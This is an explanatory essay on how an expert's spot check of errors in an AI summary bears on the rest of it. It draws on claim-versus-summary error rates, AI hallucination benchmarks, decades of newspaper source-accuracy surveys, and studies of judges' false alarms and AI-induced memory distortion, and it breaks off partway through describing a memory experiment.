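# Judging AI Summaries from the Errors Experts Can Check

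## What can an expert learn from a mistake in an AI summary?

People use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini to summarize research papers, court rulings, company reports and news. A reader who knows the subject can check some of a summary's claims, from memory or available records, but has to take the rest on trust. When this spot check turns up a mistake, the reader has to decide how much it matters for the rest of the summary.

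Suppose a cardiologist reads an AI summary of a long report on new treatments for heart failure. The summary makes 25 factual claims. Eight concern trials that the cardiologist knows well. Seven of these are right, and one gives the wrong number of patients. The remaining 17 cover drug prices, kidney medicine and a regulator's plans, which the cardiologist knows little more about than any other reader.

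Getting from that wrong number to a verdict on the summary takes three inferences, and they can fail for different reasons.

The cardiologist found one error in eight details and wants to know how often the system gets such details wrong. The observed rate is 12.5%, but eight is a very small sample. A system that gets only 3% of such details wrong will still make at least one error in about 22% of eight-detail checks, so this system could easily be fairly accurate.

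The next step is extrapolation, which means inferring the error rate of the 17 unchecked claims from that of the eight checked ones. The eight are the claims the cardiologist happened to know about, not a random sample of the 25, and the system may do better or worse on drug prices than on well-known heart trials. Checking more cardiology claims would therefore not help much.

Whether an AI system's error rate is acceptable depends on what its summaries will be used for. Zhou, He, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 230 real financial questions in *AgenticFinBench*. One system, built on the Chinese model Kimi K3, wrote that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, when the evidence it had retrieved showed a fall of about 17%. This error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what Pop Mart sells, but it does matter to someone deciding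 whether to buy the shares. The study also scores false claims by their effect on the answer. On a 100-point scale, it deducts 3 points if the claim leaves intact what the question asked for, 12 if it weakens a substantive fact or comparison, and 25 if it reverses the main conclusion.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The best-known account of an expert in this position is about newspapers. In *Why Speculate?*, a speech to the International Leadership Forum, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described someone reading a newspaper story on a subject they know well. The story is full of mistakes and sometimes even reverses cause and effect. The reader then turns to the foreign news and believes it. "You turn the page, and forget what you know," Crichton said. He called this the Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and, he admitted, because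 a famous name made both himself and the effect sound more important.

This was an anecdote in a speech. Crichton had no count of errors and no study of readers, and he had told the audience at the start that he would offer his views "without any factual support", as a joke about the speculation he was attacking. (Facts existed: for decades, surveys of people named in news stories had been finding errors in about half of the stories.)

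The anecdote also combines two claims. The first is that press coverage of any field is full of errors, as people who work in that field can see. The second is that readers notice these errors but don't become more skeptical of the next page. Either could be true without the other. If most coverage is decent, readers have little reason to distrust the rest.

*Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, an essay by a biomedical researcher, disputes Crichton's claim about the press. Leading newspapers' stories on the researcher's own subjects had seemed accurate to the researcher. The essay describes a scientist who complained about headlines that credited Neanderthal genes for early rising, because the genes explain only a small part of the variation between people. The title of his own talk asked whether Neanderthals were keeping him up at night, which overstated the finding just as much and also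 got its direction wrong. The researcher suspects that experts enjoy catching journalists out and treat small slips as proof of total ignorance. The essay draws on one person's experience of non-political stories in the best papers, so it is about as anecdotal as Crichton's account, but it raises the possibility, which Crichton left out, that the expert may be overreacting.

By calling the habit "amnesia", Crichton assumed that readers who remembered the errors would distrust the foreign pages too. He backed this with the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which he rendered as "untruthful in one part, untruthful in all". People dispute whether errors in one field are good evidence about another, and a newspaper reader could reasonably reply that different people wrote the two pages. Holden Karnofsky, in *Gell-Mann Earworms*, mostly sides with Crichton and tries to keep the thought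 "I can't trust this" constantly in mind. A serious drawback is that he studies few topics, and his first answer to most questions about the news is that he doesn't know. More recently, the blogger Jim Nielsen applied Crichton's idea to AI in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*.

### Claims, details and the gist

A claim here is one statement that can be true or false on its own. A single sentence may contain several. For example, "The trial, which began in 2019, enrolled 3,000 patients in 12 countries" contains three. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) divided the answers of AI legal-research tools into minimal statements that a checker could verify independently. On their main set of questions, the answers averaged between 4 and 18 claims, depending on the tool. The financial answers in the study by Zhou and colleagues were longer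 and averaged between 28 and 127 claims.

A detail is a specific claim, such as a name, number, date, quotation or single finding. The gist is the main message a reader takes away about what happened or what researchers found, how certain it is and how far it applies. The size of the cardiologist's trial is a detail, while the gist is that a drug probably helps older patients with one form of heart failure. Experts catch errors in details more easily because they can usually check them against a record.

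An AI answer can get the main ideas right and the details wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies the faults that scholars found in AI answers to scholarly questions, has a category called "High-level concepts correct but details wrong". But a wrong detail can also make the main idea wrong. In another case from the same paper, a scholar asked about BVI (blade-vortex interaction) noise, the sound of helicopter rotor blades striking swirling air. The system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and went on to discuss the wrong kind of sound source.

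People who grade an answer as a whole can miss errors in its parts. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), annotators rated medical answers both overall and section by section. Most answers that had three or more sections and the highest possible overall rating still had an error in at least one section. Across the data, overall ratings fell as the share of faulty sections rose, but only loosely (a correlation of −0.39).

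### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if it says only what its source text supports. A faithful summary can still be false, because the source may be wrong. If a newspaper reports an unemployment rate of 6.4% when the rate was 4.6%, a faithful summary of the article will repeat 6.4%, and an economist who knows the real figure will mark it as an error.

Zhou and colleagues checked separately whether the retrieved material supported each claim and whether outside evidence confirmed or refuted it. In one case, a system explaining a chapter of Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor* stated that inflation had averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. The claim was faithful to the reading notes the system had found online, which gave 3%, but it was false. Graham's book gives about 2.5% for that period and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. In another case,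 a system correctly defined the cost of capital as covering both lenders' interest and the return that shareholders demand, but nothing it had retrieved contained a definition.

The second kind is common. If the study had counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, meaning something the AI system made up, between 43% and 91% of those labels would have been wrong, depending on the system. Das and colleagues, by contrast, do count a claim as hallucinated when their evidence merely fails to support it, so their main rates measure support more than truth.

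An expert working from memory can check only whether a summary is true. The cardiologist knows that the patient number is wrong but can't tell, without opening the original report, whether the AI system garbled it or copied it. This makes no difference to someone about to quote the number, but it matters a great deal to someone judging the system, because a copied error is a sign that the report needs checking, not that the system distorts what it reads.

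### Two ways to count errors

The claim error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the summary error rate is the share of summaries with at least one error. Both rates appear in published figures, and they can differ greatly for the same texts.

Suppose each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and that an error in one claim makes an error in another no more or less likely. A single claim is then right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* claims in a summary are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

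summary error rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 3% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a 25-claim summary contains at least one error is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. So "97% of claims are correct" and "more than half of summaries contain an error" can describe the same system. A reader who sees only the second figure may well conclude that half of what the system writes is false, when the average summary has less than one wrong claim. By the same calculation, a newspaper with a mistake in half of its 25-claim stories would have about 2.7% of its claims wrong.

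The cardiologist can apply the formula to the 17 unchecked claims. At an error rate of 3% per claim, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is wrong. At the observed rate of one in eight, that chance would rise to about 90%, and the cardiologist should expect about two errors.

Real errors are not independent, though. One misreading can spoil several claims, as it did in the answer about BVI noise, and hard questions attract more errors than easy ones. This is clustering, and it lowers the summary error rate for a given claim error rate, because the errors pile up in fewer summaries. At 3% and 25 claims the possible range is wide. If every error sat in a wholly false summary, only 3% of summaries would be affected; if no summary had more than one error, 75% would be. Two of the studies above give enough numbers to compare the formula with what happened:

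| System and study | Claims per answer | Claims with a fault | Answers with a fault, by the formula | Answers with a fault, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the Pi software, finance (Zhou and colleagues) | 126.8 | 0.62% | 55% | 41.7% |
| DuMate, finance (Zhou and colleagues) | 38.7 | 2.38% | 61% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 with keyword search, EU data protection law (Das and colleagues) | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
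| Llama 3 8B with keyword search, a national civil code (Das and colleagues) | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula overestimates every time, by a wide margin for the last system. Clustering explains much of the gap, and some of it comes from using an average length when real answers vary. The finance rows count only claims that were both unsupported and false, as judged by an AI auditor. The auditor agreed with human experts on about 92% of the unsupported claims the experts reviewed, so a rate as low as 0.62% is less precise than it looks.

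Errors cluster more in some systems than in others. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, faulty answers most often had a single unsupported claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of three AI tools on a supplied set of documents, found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each, though there were only four such answers. Where errors cluster like this, the one wrong number the cardiologist found means that the same summary is more likely to contain other errors than the system's overall error rate would imply.

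The two finance systems in the table also show how the share of answers containing a hallucination can mislead. It was 41.7% for both systems, but DuMate's error rate per claim was nearly four times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had as many answers with a hallucination only because it wrote more than three times as much. Length has the same effect within one system. When Zhou and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's answers into four groups by number of claims, the share of answers with at least one false or unconfirmable claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest, even though the share of such claims stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in all four groups.

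AI companies publish error rates both per claim and per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the per-claim rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims. Improvements also differ between the two measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged mistakes, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Such a gap is mathematically expected. If the claim error rate falls by a third, from 3% to 2%, the share of 25-claim summaries containing an error falls by only about a quarter, from 53% to 40%.

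Some figures also leave out small errors. For its o3 model, OpenAI reported in 2025 that 12.7% of claims were incorrect and that 22.0% of responses had at least one *major* incorrect claim. The model's responses averaged about nine claims, so the formula predicts an error of some size in roughly 70% of them. Clustering may explain part of the gap between 22.0% and 70%, and counting only major errors probably explains most of it. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the same chart shows 4.5% and 4.8%, which are close enough that a hurried reader could mistake them for two measurements of the same thing.

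## How have researchers measured errors in the news by asking the people in it?

The finding that about half of newspaper stories contain a mistake comes from source surveys, in which researchers send a published story to someone who appears in it, whom journalists call a source, and ask that person to mark the errors. A source is in much the same position as the cardiologist. A fire captain quoted in a story about a warehouse fire knows how to spell their own name and how many engines went out, but may know nothing about the warehouse's owner, whom the story also describes.

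### The procedure

Philip Meyer and Scott Maier, two American journalism researchers, conducted the largest source survey, and Maier published its main results in 2005. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), they clipped every locally produced story with a reporter's byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 from each city. They left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials.

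They then picked one source per story, the first person in it who had witnessed or taken part in the event. They looked up addresses online and tried to get the missing ones by phone and email. They mailed no surveys until they had all 400 stories, because reporters who heard about the survey might have become more careful.

The source receives a questionnaire about the story, four pages long in this survey. It lists kinds of error for the source to tick and asks how serious each one is on a scale from 1 to 7. The list has changed little over the decades. Tillinghast (1982), in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, counted 14 standard categories. Nine cover facts that can usually be checked against a record: spellings, names, ages, other numbers, titles, addresses, other locations, times and dates. The other five are omissions, overemphasis, underemphasis, misquotes and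 faulty headlines.

Many people ignore the first letter. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that the American team sent an email invitation, a reminder postcard and three questionnaires to those who hadn't answered.

From the replies, the researchers calculate the average number of errors per story and the share of stories with at least one error. That share is the newspaper equivalent of the summary error rate. These surveys don't count the claims in each story, so they can't be used to calculate a claim error rate.

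One source can check only part of a story, so any errors in the rest go uncounted, which makes the totals too low. Sources also mark as errors some things that the reporter would defend, which makes the totals too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Eight American surveys

Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota ran the first survey in 1936. To test the common complaint that newspapers always get things wrong, he mailed 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them. He got 591 back, and 46% of those had errors. Complaints about meaning were the most common, followed by wrong names and titles, according to Porlezza's *Accuracy in Journalism* (2019), a review of this research. Many respondents said they had seen the same mistake in earlier articles, so some reporters were probably copying from old clippings.

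Charles Brown repeated the exercise in 1965 with 200 articles from 42 weekly papers in Oklahoma. The error rate he found, 41%, is the lowest in the American series, perhaps because weeklies have more time to check. Two years later Fred Berry studied three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area and separated objective errors from subjective ones, a division later researchers kept. An objective error is a wrong fact, such as a misspelled name or wrong date. A subjective error is a fault of emphasis, omission or context, which can occur even when each statement is correct.

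William Blankenburg surveyed sources of a suburban paper in California and a rural paper in Oregon, and found the highest error rate up to then, 60%. Hal Marshall compared two competing papers in Tucson and found that sources marked the same errors in both. Porlezza takes this as a sign that errors spread from one paper to another, though two reporters working from the same faulty press release would produce the same pattern. William Tillinghast spent four weeks of 1980 in the newsroom shared by the *San Jose Mercury* and *San Jose News*, mailed out 496 articles and got 270 back.

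Maier's 2005 study is much larger than any of these, covering 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers. Sources returned 3,287 of the stories. The sources found an objective error in 48% of those and an error of either kind in 61%. The figure of 59% that also circulates comes from the full project, which surveyed 22 newspapers in 20 cities, according to Carolina Data Desk's *Status Report* (2004).

Maier's paper includes a table of the whole series, which Jonathan Stray reproduced on his blog. The version here adds a last column, which shows the share of stories that would have contained an error if the same number of errors had been distributed among stories at random. With an average of *m* errors per story, that share is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ becomes this when a text has many claims and each is unlikely to be wrong.

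| Year | Investigator | Stories | Errors per story | Stories with an error | Expected if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Charnley | 591 | 0.77 | 46% | 54% |
| 1965 | Brown | 143 | 0.86 | 41% | 58% |
| 1967 | Berry | 270 | 1.52 | 54% | 78% |
| 1968 | Blankenburg | 332 | 1.17 | 60% | 69% |
| 1974 | Marshall | 267 | 1.12 | 52% | 67% |
| 1980 | Tillinghast | 270 | 0.91 | 47% | 60% |
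| 1999 | Maier | 286 | 1.13 | 55% | 68% |
| 2005 | Maier and Meyer | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% | 74% |

In all eight surveys, the share of stories with at least one error is lower than it would be if errors were spread at random, so errors cluster in newspaper stories as they do in AI answers. In most of the surveys, a story with any error had about two.

Objective and subjective errors also tended to occur in the same stories. Porlezza and colleagues report that 48.2% of American stories had objective errors and 46.5% had subjective ones. Since only 61% had either kind, about 34% must have had both. Roughly 70% of stories with an objective error therefore also had a subjective one, compared with about 25% of those without an objective error.

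This clustering gives some support to spot checks, because it suggests that a story with a wrong name or date is more likely to have errors in the parts that are harder to check. But some of the clustering comes from the sources and the questionnaire, since the same person marked both kinds of error. A fussy source will tick more boxes of every kind, and a source could report one garbled quotation both as a misquote (objective) and as a distorted quote (subjective). We can't tell from these figures how much of the clustering these effects explain.

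### Why the rates are only roughly comparable

The figures in the table fit a flat error rate in American journalism at least as well as a rising one. The share of stories with errors went from 46% in 1936 to 61% in 2005, and Porlezza and Russ-Mohl say that American research has documented rising error rates. But the 61% includes subjective errors, which surveys didn't count systematically until Berry's. Maier's rate for objective errors alone, 48%, is almost the same as Charnley's 46%. That comparison is imperfect too, because Charnley's most common category, errors of meaning, sounds fairly subjective.

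Researchers have also differed on which errors they classify as objective and which as subjective. Berry treated misquotes as objective, but Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, moved them to the subjective group after reading the complaints, most of which depended on judgment. This choice affects any comparison of objective errors alone, but not the number of stories with at least one error of either kind.

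The stories also differed in length. In San Jose, sources found errors in 40% of stories under ten inches long and 63% of those over twenty inches. A survey of longer stories will therefore show a higher error rate even if the reporters are equally careful.

Error rates also vary by subject, but specialized stories don't consistently have more or fewer errors. Tillinghast cites earlier surveys of science stories and other specialized coverage that found between 2.16 and 6.2 errors per story, with only 9% to 31% of stories free of error. In San Jose, sources found errors in 32% of specialized stories, compared with 63% of general-interest stories. But most of those specialized stories were about education and transportation, which are probably easier for a reporter to cover than science.

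Some of the published numbers are doubtful. The table lists 286 stories and a 55% error rate for the 1999 survey of the *News & Observer* in Raleigh, North Carolina, which would mean about 157 stories had errors. But WNYC's radio report *Newspaper Errors* said that 262 sources had found mistakes, and another WNYC segment gave the rate as 59%. The 286 may be the number of stories with errors, not the number returned.

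It helps to check what each percentage in this literature is a percentage of, because some accounts confuse the counts. Stray writes that Maier checked 4,800 stories, but that is the number sent out, not the number returned. A table in Porlezza's review lists the same 4,800 alongside 504 for the Swiss survey, which is a count of replies. Newswatch at one point describes 1,220 stories with errors as 1,220 errors. None of these mistakes changes the conclusion that sources find errors in about half of stories.

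### Switzerland, Italy and the people who didn't reply

Until the late 2000s nearly all of this research was American. Between May and December 2008 Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated Maier's survey with five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy. They took 200 signed articles from each paper, leaving out wire-service stories. They contacted each source only once, apart from a single reminder, a second questionnaire sent to those who hadn't answered within two weeks.

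Swiss sources found objective errors in 60% of stories and Italian sources in 52%, compared with 48% for American sources. Rates ranged from 57% to 63% among the Swiss papers and from 42% to 57% among the American ones, so the best Swiss paper did about as well as the worst American one.

Porlezza and colleagues nevertheless warn against concluding that the Swiss press is less accurate. They had only five newspapers from each country, and Swiss sources may be less willing to overlook a small mistake. Editing may also explain the difference. American newspapers traditionally had at least two full-time editors go over a story before it ran, while European reporters tend to review each other's work. Porlezza's later review makes editing the main explanation, but the 2012 paper only suggested it as one possibility and didn't test it.

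The Italian figure has a more basic problem, which is that only 154 of the 1,000 Italian sources replied. The response rate at *Il Giornale di Sicilia* was so low (5%) that the researchers replaced another southern paper they had planned to use with one from Genoa. They call the Italian results exploratory.

Nonresponse doesn't bias a survey's estimate of the error rate if the sources who reply are like those who don't. If they differ, the estimate will be wrong, and the replies won't show it. Researchers can still easily calculate the range of possible rates, from the lowest, which assumes that none of the missing sources would have found an error, to the highest, which assumes that all of them would have.

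| Country | Stories sent | Stories returned | Objective error in returned stories | Possible range for all stories sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33–65% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30–80% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8–93% |

The ends of these ranges are very unlikely, but a moderate difference between the sources who replied and those who didn't is enough to matter. If those who didn't reply would have found errors in 30% of their stories, the American rate would fall from 48% to 42% and the Italian rate from 52% to 33%.

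The bias could go in either direction. Someone whose name the paper got wrong has a reason to fill in a six-page questionnaire, and someone with no complaint may not bother, which would make the published rates too high. But the researchers suspect that some Italians didn't respond because they thought the survey would change nothing at the newspapers. If those people had the worst experiences with the press, the published rate is too low.

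The usual margin of error, about 8 percentage points either way for 154 replies, covers only random sampling error and not nonresponse. Macmillan's *Nonsampling errors*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, says that bias from nonresponse can easily overwhelm random sampling error. Sending more letters doesn't help if the same share of people ignore them. Doubling the Italian sample at a 15% response rate would narrow the margin to under 6 points but leave the range of 8% to 93% unchanged. *Chinks in the armor* calls this "permanent uncertainty", a term it takes from the statistician Charles Manski.

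In 2009 Fox, Knowlton, Maguire and Trench studied 14 Irish newspapers. Besides surveying sources, they separately fact-checked 54 items, a small check that doesn't depend on replies. They found at least one error in 29 of the items, or 54%. With so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%, but the result makes it less likely that the figure of one story in two only reflects which sources reply to surveys.

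### Published corrections

Newspapers print corrections, and counting those would be much cheaper than writing to thousands of people. Maier tested how well this would work at ten of the newspapers from the big survey, using only objective errors because there should be less dispute about those. As Slate reported, about 69% of the 3,600 sources replied, and they marked 2,615 objective errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. None of the ten corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

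A newspaper prints a correction only if someone notices the error, reports it and persuades the paper to correct it. Sources never reported most of the errors they noticed. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that only about one source in ten had told the paper. Many of the rest thought the error too small to report. Others expected a correction to do little good, or feared that the paper would retaliate. In the earlier Raleigh survey, just 1% of the sources who found mistakes had contacted the paper.

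Reporting an error rarely led to a correction. Sources said they had reported errors in 130 of the stories, and four of these got a correction (3.1%), compared with 19 of the other 1,090 stories (1.7%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Maier relied on sources to say what was an error, and reporters often disagree with sources about that. Editors may have looked into some complaints and rightly rejected them. But even if half of the 1,220 stories had been accurate, and all 23 corrections had gone to the other half, the papers would still have corrected fewer than 4% of the flawed stories.

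The number of corrections therefore depends mostly on how hard a newspaper looks for its mistakes and how willing it is to admit them, and a newspaper that prints many may well be more accurate than one that prints none. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. The better explanation for the increase, which Slate's columnist favors, is that the *Times* had begun inviting readers to report mistakes by email and on a toll-free number, not that it was making more of them.

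Corrected errors may not be typical either. Newswatch reports that corrections seemed more likely for front-page stories, serious errors and stories with many errors, although 23 corrections were too few to establish this. Likewise, if most people who spot a wrong detail in an AI summary just close the window, the number of complaints will be a poor guide to the number of errors.

### Surveys since Maier's

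The last big American survey is more than twenty years old. The most notable one since then is *Credibility and the Media as a Political Institution* (Blach-Ørsten and Burkal, 2014), which surveyed people who had appeared in leading Danish news media. These sources found objective errors in 14.1% of stories, less than a third of the American rate. They found factual errors more often in television stories than in newspaper stories, according to a summary of the study by the European Journalism Observatory.

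The Danish result is hard to interpret. Leading news organizations may make fewer mistakes than the regional papers in the other surveys, Danish sources may be more forgiving, or the questions may have prompted them less. The result does show that surveys don't always find errors in half of all stories. Anyone comparing AI summaries with the press should treat that figure as a finding about mostly regional, mostly American newspapers.

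Source surveys of general news seem to have become very rare since 2015. The newest in Porlezza's 2019 table of the main studies is the Swiss survey, whose fieldwork dates from 2008. *Accuracy in Online Media* (Brautović, Buratović Maštrapa and John, 2020) studied how subjective errors spread among news sites, but it analyzed the articles and the links between them instead of asking the people in the stories.

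Researchers have largely turned from source surveys to methods that can handle far more text. *Measuring Media Accuracy* (Soroka, 2023) introduces a set of essays on these methods, and the essays do not describe source surveys. Some researchers verify stories themselves. Others rely on fact-checking organizations, which choose what to check, or on ratings of whole outlets, which give little information about any one story.

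Another approach compares coverage with official data. In one of the essays, Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare six American television networks' reports on unemployment between 1999 and 2020 with changes in the official rate. Coverage on CNN and the three broadcast networks followed these changes more closely than coverage on Fox and MSNBC did. In another, Kasper Welbers compares *The Guardian*'s reports on terrorism with a database of attacks in 131 countries. The total coverage of each country roughly matched the number of attacks there, but the average attack in North America, Europe or Australia got far more coverage than one elsewhere.

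These methods don't rely on people answering letters, so they avoid the problem of nonresponse. But they measure whether the coverage as a whole gives the right picture, rather than whether the details in each story are correct. A newspaper could get every name, date and death toll right and still give readers a badly skewed idea of where terrorism happens. It could also show the overall pattern accurately while misspelling half the names.

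## How far can the expert's own verdict be trusted?

Spot checks and source surveys both count the claims a person marks as wrong, and that person can be mistaken. The fire captain in the warehouse story may miss a wrong street name, or may misremember when the engines arrived and mark a correct time as an error.

These two faults need separate measures. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that a judge marks as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the judge marks as wrong. If *p* is the true claim error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

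share of claims marked = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The first term covers the real errors the judge caught, and the second covers correct claims that the judge marked by mistake. Most claims in a decent summary are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce a lot of marks. Take an expert who catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 2% of correct claims:

| Claims that are wrong | Claims the expert marks | Marks that are real errors |
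|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 55% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 82% |
| 30% | 25.4% | 94% |

This expert makes a very accurate system look almost three times as bad as it is, and a poor one slightly better. An expert's false alarms matter more as AI systems become more accurate.

False alarms also accumulate over a long text, as errors do. If this expert reads 25 correct claims, there is about a 40% chance that they will mark at least one as an error. The source surveys publish the share of stories with at least one error, so that figure is very sensitive to false alarms. A researcher who knows both rates can correct for them, but measuring them requires claims that someone else has already established as true or false.

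### Disputed errors in the news

Surveys of news sources have mostly lacked such a set, and the nearest substitute has been to ask the reporters. William Tillinghast, who ran the San Jose survey, found that reporters, especially younger ones, often insisted their work was accurate when sources alleged errors. He concluded that "much of what is perceived as error is instead a difference of opinion" (quoted by Porlezza and colleagues). Scott Maier found in a 2003 study of journalists' use of mathematics that sources and reporters often disagreed even about numbers, particularly where there was room for interpretation.

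None of this gives us a false-alarm rate. Reporters have an interest in denying mistakes, so a denial is weak evidence that the source was wrong.

William Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. The sources may have been lenient, which would lower the detection rate for those reporters' mistakes, but the reporters may also have made fewer mistakes about people they knew. Gary Lawrence and David Grey later interviewed reporters and sources from Blankenburg's sample about subjective errors, and the sources blamed these errors partly on a lack of personal contact. If the sources were right, knowing a source helps reporters avoid some errors.

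Kocher and Shaw proposed a method in 1979 that doesn't rely on the source's opinion. In "record comparison", researchers choose an official record in advance, treat it as correct and compare the story with it. A court file can settle the date of a conviction, whatever the defendant or the reporter remembers. But Porlezza and colleagues point out that most of what a news story reports has no counterpart in any official record. The method therefore gives a more reliable verdict, but on a smaller and less interesting part of the story, and it can't be used to judge whether the story gave the defense too little space.

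The 2009 Irish study, whose fact-check found errors in 29 of 54 items, also surveyed sources. Of the 134 who replied, only 3.4% rated the errors they found as serious or very serious, and Fox and colleagues suggested that the industry might welcome this. (No whole number of people out of 134 comes to 3.4%, so the percentage probably refers to a smaller group, or to errors instead of people.)

The simplest reading of these figures is that about half of the items contained a mistake and that few mistakes bothered the people in the stories much. The figures don't show that the sources missed most of the errors, because one measures how serious the errors seemed and the other whether there were any. The fact-check was also a separate exercise. To find out what share of the errors the sources caught, the researchers would have needed sources and checkers to mark the same stories, and then to compare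 their marks error by error.

### One verdict on a whole summary

Researchers who evaluate AI summaries often ask people to give each summary a single verdict, faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual rule, a summary is unfaithful if the source text doesn't support every sentence in it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow this rule. They suspected that people call a summary faithful when most of it is right.

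The researchers took four collections containing about 22,000 summaries, each with one overall verdict. Nobody had recorded what the original judges thought of each sentence, so they had five openly available language models judge the sentences. They then gave each summary two scores. The minimum score is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise, which is the strict rule. The mean score is the share of sentences that pass. A three-sentence summary with one bad sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

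If people follow the strict rule, their verdicts should match the minimum better than the mean. In two of the collections, the mean matched better for all five models that judged the sentences. In the other two, it matched better for three of the five. But none of the correlations exceeded 0.47, so neither rule predicts the verdicts well.

Model errors could also explain this pattern. One false alarm by a model lowers a perfect summary's minimum score from 1 to 0 but barely changes its mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the models had to be to rule out this explanation. A human annotator then judged 492 sentences without seeing the models' answers. The models were accurate enough, disagreeing with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and the collection.

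The more direct evidence comes from summaries that people had passed as faithful even though all five models marked at least one sentence as unfaithful. These made up 40% of the passed summaries in the AggreFact-Other collection, and 2%, 7% and 14% in the other three. An annotator reread 78 of the marked sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful, including 22 of the 28 from AggreFact-Other. This suggests that very roughly 30% of the passed summaries in AggreFact-Other contained a real error. That estimate leaves out errors that at least one of the five models missed.

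The 14% figure is for HaluEval, by far the largest collection. It may be weak evidence about people, because *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator. The best remaining evidence is AggreFact-Other, whose 644 summaries averaged only about two sentences each. If people overlook a bad sentence in a text that short, a general impression of a 25-claim summary is probably worth very little, so the cardiologist should give a verdict on each claim.

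### Claims that two careful judges can mark differently

Judging a summary claim by claim doesn't remove every disagreement. Ding and colleagues annotated 2,044 sentences from 412 AI summaries and set aside two kinds of sentence on which competent people could reach opposite verdicts.

The larger group, called "Out-Dependent", consists of sentences that follow from the source text only with the help of outside knowledge. One article said that in 1963 no one younger than Jack Nicklaus had ever worn a green jacket, and that he received his sixth in 1986. An AI summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, so they will see nothing wrong. Someone who doesn't follow golf will find no mention of the wins in the article and may call the sentence made up.

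On average, about 9% of the models' sentences relied on outside knowledge. About 6% were hallucinated, even with strong models such as GPT-5. Many evaluation guidelines leave open whether outside knowledge is allowed, and counting it as an error could more than double a system's apparent error rate.

Expertise probably makes this worse. The cardiologist can fill in a missing step so easily that they never notice it was missing. They will be good at marking false claims but rather bad at marking unsupported ones.

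In the second group, the wording is ambiguous. One summary said that a Chinese factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dated the protests to 2007 but gave no date for the move. The sentence is correct if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but unsupported if it refers to the relocation. Knowing more about the factory won't settle which meaning is right, so the best a judge can do is record both.

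### When the summary changes the judge

Reading a summary can change what the reader thinks they know, so the judge's knowledge may not stay fixed, as we have assumed so far. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied this with two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The only difference is the road sign, a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

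The researchers first gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older, lightweight model, and asked for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central details, and 19 of the 20 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian.

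Two cartoon clips and 20 summaries are too few to establish how often AI systems get videos wrong in general, but they show a weakness of marking a text line by line. The summary that leaves out the collision may contain no false sentences, in which case a judge who only checks whether each sentence is correct would find nothing to mark.

For the memory experiment, the researchers recruited American adults online. Of the 360 who began, 331 finished and 328 passed the attention checks. Participants watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about what they had seen. All the summaries were based on one that ChatGPT had written. For some participants, the researchers planted an error in the summary by changing the road sign, so that a person who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign or the reverse.

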